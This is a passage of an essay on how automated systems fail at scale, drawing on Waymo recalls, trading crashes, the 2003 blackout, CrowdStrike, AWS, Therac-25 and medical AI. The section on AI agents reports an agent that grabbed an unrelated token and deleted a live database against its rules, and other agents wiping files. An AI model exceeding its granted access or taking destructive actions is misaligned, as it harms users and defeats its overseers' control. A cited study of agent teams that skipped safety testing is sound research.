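Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs the same software across its fleet, so its cars can share a flaw just as copies of the weapons Scharre describes can. The company describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) how an error reached all its driverless cars.

Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the old features and the new predictions combined, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The combination could be dangerous even if neither the old features nor the new release was faulty on its own.

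Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and by 17 November, 56 days after the first incident, the company had updated every affected car. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour but no collisions. It noted that the cars could still detect and avoid people as they passed the buses. This ability made the error less dangerous, whereas the skills that still worked in the Tempe car kept it moving towards Herzberg.

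"Recall" is a slightly misleading word here, since no car had to go back to a workshop. Waymo owns the cars and had updated all of them, over 12 days, before it filed the recall on 10 December. Fleet-wide software updates can spread a repair nearly as fast as they spread an error, provided the engineers have found the right repair.

Waymo's update may not have stopped its cars from passing school buses. The NTSB is investigating incidents of this kind from January 2026 in Austin, Texas, according to NTSB records. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March, according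 to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The rate of incidents per mile could have fallen a good deal after the update, even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period since has been much longer. But the behaviour clearly did not disappear. NHTSA has yet to determine whether the later incidents come from the old error or from a different one that looks the same from outside the vehicle.

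Austin's school district had proposed a cruder remedy. In a letter that NHTSA later raised with Waymo, the district listed 19 incidents and asked the company to keep its cars off the road when pupils usually board and leave buses. That would have removed most of the danger at once, without anyone needing to understand the software.

Waymo did use this kind of remedy for another problem. Its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. Seven more incidents followed in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The software either put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone, according to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A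 Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and restricted freeway driving while it worked on an update. It began installing the update on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the federal recall record.

The problem recurred in the autumn, when Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 11 November California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. A further recall covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, and at the end of November the company had no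 final fix. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents.

A software update is meant to supply the missing skill, but it can fail if engineers have misdiagnosed the problem or the next construction site looks different. A ban instead keeps the car out of situations it can't handle. Waymo took the same approach to floods in spring 2026, after its software had let cars slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA records that the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps in all affected cars by 20 April, while the permanent remedy was still in development. But someone has to recognise a dangerous situation before the company can restrict it, and companies tend to lift restrictions once they trust their repairs, as Waymo did when it returned its cars to freeways in October.

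### Against the human record

None of this means that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that they are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer. These are Waymo's own comparisons, and such figures depend on which human drivers and roads are chosen. But even if the cars had ten times as many serious crashes as Waymo says, they would still have half as many as human drivers.

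Those figures mainly show that skill prevents harm, so they are weak support for the self-limiting claim. The cars make repeated mistakes but rarely hurt anyone, because a Waymo car that wrongly passes a school bus can still detect a child and brake. The car that killed someone in Tempe had fewer of the skills that prevent harm.

Average rates are also a poor guide to rare failures. Cruise described the October 2023 accident as its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so even a fleet several times as dangerous as human drivers could easily drive five million miles without a death. Cruise's earlier driving also gave no evidence of what the car would do with a person underneath it, because that had not happened before.

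An average also doesn't show how harm is spread over time. A fleet whose cars all run the same software could have a much better average than human drivers and still have a very bad week if a new release contained a serious flaw. Such flaws have done limited harm so far partly because road errors injure people only in particular situations. Waymo's school-bus error affected thousands of cars, but it could injure someone only when one of them met a stopped bus, drove on, and failed to avoid a child who was crossing. The cars met those buses one at a time, over weeks, so engineers had a chance to notice the pattern before anyone was hurt.

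## Trading and infrastructure failures that outrun the people in charge

Waymo's engineers had weeks to notice the school-bus error. Trading software can repeat an error more than a thousand times a second, and the money may be gone before anyone works out what is wrong. Failures in markets and infrastructure can also spread from one system to the next. Most of the best-documented cases involve ordinary software following fixed rules. They matter for AI because companies now give AI agents access to the same kinds of live systems.

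### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it made millions of trades by mistake and lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send those to the exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the program's features, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped sending small orders once the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop sending orders when the customer's order was full.

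In July 2012 Knight added code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg from all eight SMARS servers so that the flag would switch on the new code instead. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending small orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and in another 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

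The loss averaged $10.2 million a minute. If Knight had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, it would have lost about $51 million at that rate and saved about $409 million. It would probably have saved more, because losses probably ran below the average rate until an attempted repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and the flag then switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

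No safeguard stopped the trading automatically. The unexplained shares collected in a holding account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had no software to enforce the limit. The unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute. An enforced limit would have stopped the trading within a second at that pace, and in about eight seconds at a tenth of that pace.

Knight also had warnings. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and to the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in the holding account, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account collected shares from several sources.

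The failure was easy to see, which is consistent with the self-limiting claim, and SMARS would not have resisted being disconnected. But staff didn't know the cause, and the SEC criticises Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting SMARS would also have interrupted the firm's ordinary business, which may help explain why staff tried to repair it while it was still trading.

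Most of the harm stayed with Knight. Its trading moved share prices, so some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. Much of Knight's loss was a gain for the traders on the other side of its bad trades. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with the firm, the agency's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets. By then Knight had merged with another trading company. If the loss had exceeded Knight's capital, its creditors and trading partners would have had to absorb the rest.

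### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down about 4% fell another 5 or 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall to one large sale and other traders' reactions to it.

At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed, and it finished in about 20 minutes. Within the previous 12 months, the company had made a sale at least as large using methods that took price and time into account, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

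Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began selling too, largely to one another. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

This trading raised the volume, and the sell program sold faster as volume rose. If traders passed 10,000 contracts back and forth in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 more, even though no new buyer had appeared. Other firms spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis while selling the matching shares and funds. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and waiting buy orders in the E-mini market had fallen to fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of that morning's level.

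At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders and so provide the buying that the market needed. CME Group was praising its own safeguard, but the joint report describes the same sequence. The pause stopped the feedback even though the sell program that had set it off kept running for several more minutes as prices rose.

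Some individual shares were disrupted more severely. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved unusually, and so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no genuine buyers or sellers left. Orders were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder offers at prices nobody expects to trade at, so some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Stopping was a sensible precaution for each firm, but the market depended on enough of them continuing to trade.

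Most of this harm fell on whoever happened to trade at bad prices in those minutes, rather than on the company that ran the sell program. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from prices shortly before the crash, but an investor who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

The program did what its instructions required, so it is debatable whether it lacked a skill or had a bad objective. It also may not have been the only cause of the crash. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. The regulators' account of the feedback still explains why one sale could move a whole market.

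### What trading limits changed

Within weeks of the crash, US exchanges began pausing trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. In 2013 they began replacing this rule with one called "limit up-limit down", which blocks trades outside a band around a share's recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. Regulators also banned stub quotes far from the market price, a change that CME Group had called for.

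Price limits don't catch every runaway program. The first version of these limits was already in force when Knight's servers failed. A firm can lose a lot of money on small price moves if it trades enough, and Knight held positions worth $6.65 billion. Knight's own control on order prices allowed orders up to 9.5% from the market price and did not cover the 212 orders. A limit on how much the firm could trade would have been far more useful than a limit on price.

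Pauses can also do harm. Shares plunged at the opening on 24 August 2015, and safeguards delayed the start of trading in many of them. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a basket of shares but trades like a single share, and traders price it using the prices of the shares it holds. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the securities held by ETFs did not begin trading at the opening on the New York Stock Exchange. With those prices missing, ETF prices fell rapidly, which set off further pauses. Trading was paused 1,278 times that day, and 19% of ETFs fell by 20% or more.

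The pause in 2010 covered one contract at the centre of the market, and buyers came back to it within seconds. The pauses in 2015 cut some markets off from others they needed to set their own prices. Exchanges have since changed how they reopen trading after a pause. In March 2020, when the pandemic reached the US, they halted the whole stock market for 15 minutes on four days, and an industry group later judged that those halts had worked as intended. That judgement is hard to confirm because nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the halts. The evidence supports using pauses to interrupt feedback, but a badly placed pause can itself start a cascade.

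### The blackout of 2003

The blackout that hit the north-eastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003 began partly with a failure of alarm software. FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, relied on a computer alarm system to tell its control room when equipment failed. The official US-Canadian task force found that the alarms stopped working at 2:14 p.m. and that the operators did not know. Engineers later blamed a "race condition", a flaw that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order. The regional organisation that should have noticed trouble on FirstEnergy's lines had problems with its own monitoring software for most of the afternoon.

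At 3:05 a high-voltage line carrying less than half of its rated load sagged into a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, and protective equipment disconnected the line. Its power shifted to other lines, which grew hotter and sagged too. A second line touched a tree at 3:32 and a third at 3:41. When a neighbouring company called about a problem on one of the lines, FirstEnergy's operators discounted the report because they had seen no alarm.

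Smaller lines then overloaded one after another. Just before 4:06 a protective device on a major line responded to heavy current and low voltage as if they were a short circuit and disconnected the line. Power surged onto other routes, and lines and power stations shut down across the region. Within about seven minutes some 50 million people had lost electricity.

Operators had nearly two hours between the alarm failure and the loss of that last line, but they did not know they needed to act. After the line was lost, the failures came too quickly for anyone to stop them. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand could have prevented the blackout. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts the blackout cut off.

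The self-limiting claim is hard to apply to the alarm software. The software failed and achieved nothing, which is consistent with the first premise, but because it raised no alarms, the operators went on believing that all was well. The protective equipment mostly worked as intended. It saved individual lines from damage by disconnecting them, but each disconnection put more strain on the remaining lines.

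Most of the harm fell on people who had never been FirstEnergy's customers. The task force cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Public health researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that it caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City, hundreds of miles from where it began in Ohio.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

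On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed customers' computers around the world. Its software runs on each computer and watches for attacks, and the company frequently sends it small files describing new threats. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crashes.

Earlier that year CrowdStrike had introduced a new type of threat description with 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Tests missed the mismatch, partly because every test file accepted anything in the last field, so the program never had to look for a 21st value. The first files sent to customers did the same. The file of 19 July was the first to require the program to check the 21st value. The program tried to read beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

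CrowdStrike checked each file with a separate tool before release, but it had built that tool, too, on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values, so the tool approved the file. The company then released the new file without running it through the program that would read it or trying it on a small group of customers first.

According to its earlier account, CrowdStrike released the file at 4:09 a.m. Universal Time and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 5:27. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, or about 109,000 a minute. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one computer in a thousand and waited to see what happened, about 8,500 would have crashed.

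Withdrawing the file after 78 minutes protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. CrowdStrike's software loads early as Windows starts, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. How quickly people stop a faulty action can therefore be a poor guide to how long the harm lasts.

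CrowdStrike, the deployer, bore only part of the harm. The rest fell on its customers, including airlines, hospitals and banks, and on the people they served. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at $500 million.

This was not an AI failure. CrowdStrike's software contains machine-learning models, but the company describes them as separate from the faulty files. Like a partly failing AI system, though, the program did most of its job well and had deep access to the machine, so a single missing check was enough to crash the whole computer.

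### Amazon's outage of October 2025

The Amazon outage also began with a race condition, and it spread to 141 of the company's services. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies, and many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through an address record, which Amazon's software updates constantly.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two copies of the updating program interfered with each other. One copy, which was running unusually slowly, checked that its list of addresses was newer than the list in use. Before it applied its list, the other copy applied a much newer one. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, then overwrote the newer list with its old one. The faster copy then deleted old lists, including the one now in use. That left DynamoDB with an empty address record, which the software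 could not repair by itself.

Other services then failed in turn:

| Pacific time, 19–20 October | What failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | New connections to DynamoDB | The address record was empty |
| 2:25 a.m. | Starting new virtual servers | Amazon's control software had lost track of its physical machines and could not re-register them fast enough |
| 5:28 a.m. | Network connections for some new servers | A backlog of delayed network settings |
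| 5:30 a.m. | Some load balancers, which share out traffic among servers | Health checks failed on new servers that had no network settings yet |
| 7:04 a.m. | Parts of other services, including one that runs call centres | The failed health checks had taken away capacity they needed |

Engineers had restored the address record by 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the outage began. The main disruption lasted 14 and a half hours, until 2:20 that afternoon, so more than four-fifths of it came after engineers had fixed the original fault. Some customers' database clusters remained unavailable until 4:05 the next morning.

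The recovery caused much of the later trouble. Amazon's control software checks in with each physical machine every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to re-register so many machines at once that the registrations expired before it could finish them, which created more work. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new requests and restarting parts of the system, and about 75 minutes later the machines were registered again.

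Safeguards made things worse here too. Amazon ran several independent copies of the updating program so that one could carry on if another failed, which made the race condition possible. The health checks meant to take broken servers out of use also removed healthy ones. Engineers restored capacity at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic response to failed checks. Amazon later said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when checks fail. The limit would reduce the damage from mistaken checks but wouldn't make the checks more accurate.

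Most of the harm fell on Amazon's customers and the people who used their services. Callers to companies that used Amazon's call-centre service got busy tones or silence. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage also disrupted the sleep of people with internet-connected mattresses. Those people may never have heard of DynamoDB, let alone been able to prepare for its failure.

### AI agents with access to live systems

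PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed data to be deleted. Railway's system deleted the volume, which contained the live database, without asking for confirmation, and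 the whole thing took nine seconds.

The agent was skilled enough to find a working token and write a valid command, but it apparently did not know that the volume also served the live system. When asked to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. A language model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of what led to the command, though this one fits the facts. The agent also admitted breaking a rule against destructive commands, so ignorance may not be the whole explanation.

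Nobody could realistically have stepped in within nine seconds, so the lasting harm depended on whether anyone could undo the deletion. When Crane wrote, it looked as though the backups had gone too, and PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the company later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletion commands sent by programs took effect at once. The company has since extended the delay to those commands, which gives customers time to reverse a deletion even if the agent is no more competent.

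Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious. By either account, PocketOS unknowingly gave the agent far more power than the task needed.

The harm spread beyond PocketOS to the rental firms and their customers. The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms piece bookings together from payment records, calendars and emails. The later recovery limited the lasting damage but came too late for that Saturday's customers.

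Abdelwahab argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make matters worse. Knight Capital's staff are a counterexample. They kept trying to repair a system that was still trading, and one of their repairs spread the fault to seven more servers.

Similar reports have followed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of television. Reporters pick such stories because they are dramatic, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents delete things by mistake. But they do show that an agent with permission to delete can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

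### Teams of agents that check less

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams often caught fewer mistakes than single agents. They compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

In one task the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. A program that kept to the budget would miss at least half of the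 cases, so the agents had to decide how much to prioritize safety over cost.

The teams' programs generally caught fewer cases. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

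The researchers attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams tested less than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they did discover it. Across all the models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Among runs with similar testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference shrank to about 4 points.

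That comparison alone can't prove that the missing checks caused the gap, since runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. The researchers tested this more directly by changing who was responsible. When the manager made one coder responsible for the whole program's safety and let that coder change any part of it, the share of cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher than for ordinary teams. Adding a written safety specification raised the improvement to about 32 points. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

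CrowdStrike made a similar mistake without any AI agents. Its checking tool approved the file, but the company did not test the file and the program together. In the sepsis task, a coder could likewise finish its own part properly while nobody tried the whole program on patient records. The team then has a partial failure. Its members can still write code well, but the team loses the ability to notice what the code does, so an error that a test would have caught can remain until the program is in use.

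The findings were less clear in a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had a gap of about 3 percentage points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Differences in testing, discovery and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and chose tasks in which earlier research had found that teams did worse, so their results don't show how much worse teams do in general. The hospital task involved no real patients, but if a hospital used such a program, missed cases would harm patients, while the hospital would save $3,500 on each patient it sent home untreated.

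## Medical systems that repeat an unnoticed error

In medicine, an error can continue for months before anyone recognises it, whereas Knight Capital's staff knew within minutes that something was wrong. Medical errors can be hard to notice because the patients are already ill, a missed diagnosis can look like ordinary care, and each doctor sees only a few of the cases. Such errors challenge the premise that incompetence is easy to see.

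### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. The machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), ran software that followed fixed rules. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' records.

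The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours it fired the electrons at a target to make X-rays. This took about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the machine fired at the current used for X-rays with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a concentrated and dangerous beam.

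AECL's earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to keep the beam off when the machine was not set up safely. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when her patient needed electrons. She quickly corrected it to "e". The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the software did not register changes to the prescription. The machine moved the turntable to the electron position but kept the beam settings for X-rays. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready".

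When she turned the beam on, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. The display also showed a dose of only 6 units, out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did after a pause. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam struck him again. She didn't know, because neither the video monitor nor the intercom was working. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 rads his doctors had prescribed. He died of complications five months later.

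The overdose itself probably caused the reassuring number on the display. An AECL engineer later explained that the beam had overloaded the detectors that measured the dose. In Hamilton, Ontario, the previous July, the display had read "no dose" while an operator tried five times to treat a woman. An AECL technician later estimated that she had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

The machine did signal a fault, but it signaled so many harmless ones that operators stopped worrying about them. A therapist at one clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

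A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software added one to a counter each time it ran through its set-up routine, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. An operator happened to press "set" at that moment. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL repaired the fault by giving the counter a fixed value instead of adding to it.

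### Twenty months of separate explanations

The first known injury happened in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. In February 1987, just over 20 months later, US and Canadian regulators told AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. Hospitals did not have to report such injuries at the time, so each hospital mostly saw only its own case and looked for a local cause.

In Marietta, a technician told the burned patient that the machine couldn't have burned her, and her doctors kept sending her back for more treatment. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and claimed that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In Yakima, a patient developed striped burns in December 1985, and staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL told the staff in writing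 that the Therac-25 could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the Tyler fault either and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986. Four days later the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died of the overdose within three weeks.

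This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could trigger the fault whenever they wanted. It appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, so experienced operators were more likely to cause an overdose than engineers testing the machine at their own pace.

The Therac-20 contained the same bug as the Therac-25 but injured nobody. At the University of Chicago, when new students entered prescriptions in unusual ways, the machine blew fuses or tripped its breakers, sometimes three times a week. The protective circuits kept the beam off and made the error noticeable, and a physicist eventually traced it to the software. The comparison strongly suggests that, at least in the Tyler accidents, the Therac-25's lack of these circuits mattered more than the quality of its code.

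### Epic's sepsis model

Unlike the Therac-25, which acted on patients directly, many newer medical systems only advise, so a doctor can ignore them or act without them. More than half of US hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which also offers a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model's first version before independent researchers had adequately tested it.

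In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a test. They compared the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at their hospital in 2018 and 2019 with records of who developed sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of stays, but a flagged patient had only a 12% chance of having sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Staff who rechecked patients at every alert would have needed 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours.

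The study measured these prediction errors but not how many patients they harmed. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60% of the patients the model missed still received antibiotics in time. The model also flagged 183 patients whose treatment was late. These figures imply that treatment was late in about 870 cases and that the model flagged only about a fifth of them. The model gave little help in the cases where doctors needed it, but they were still looking for sepsis themselves, which protected many patients from its mistakes.

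Epic disputed the findings. It said its system had helped save thousands of lives and that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. But a low threshold should also have made the model miss fewer cases, and it still missed two-thirds of all cases.

Researchers often judge sepsis models by how often they score a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83% for its model, but the Michigan team found 63%. Epic had developed the model by dating the start of sepsis from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by identifying patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. A later study of 77,000 patients, described by University of Michigan (2024), raised the same concern. The model appeared to be 87% accurate when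 the researchers included its scores from the whole hospital stay, but some of those scores came too late to help.

Epic has since replaced the model with version 2. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. It scored 82% to 92% on the same measure, against 65% to 84% for version 1. The researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases, so 40% went unflagged. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

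Even this careful study could not count every missed case, because it identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both missed a patient's sepsis and nobody treated it, the study recorded that patient as not having sepsis. It also did not measure whether the model reduced deaths. Delay is dangerous, however. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

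### Language models that sort patients

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give health advice to the public, including how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 written cases. They presented each case in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race and sex, and collected 960 responses. Three doctors had decided beforehand how urgent each case was. Half of the cases had a single right answer:

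| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 7% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 23% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 52% |

The errors at the two extremes have very different consequences. People who could have stayed at home mostly got advice to book an appointment, which takes time and money. In 33 of the 64 responses for people who needed emergency care, the advice was that they could wait a day or two.

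The 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often the model misses emergencies in general because it covers only two illnesses. Severe asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and a dangerous complication of diabetes accounted for the rest. In a further test on textbook emergencies such as stroke, none of the model's 128 responses missed the emergency. The model seems to have had more trouble when the danger depended on how a patient's condition was likely to develop.

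Its wrong answers could also sound competent. In the asthma case, it correctly identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but then argued that this did not prove an emergency. A worried patient would have had little reason to doubt the advice.

As a safeguard, ChatGPT Health can display a banner directing people to a crisis line. In a case about a man with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description included only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. Someone who doesn't see the banner has no way of knowing that it should have appeared.

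Other tests have gone better. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department, while the online symptom checker of Britain's NHS 111 service missed one. People make these mistakes too. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on real cases reported to regulators for incorrect triage, and the checker triaged 91% of them correctly.

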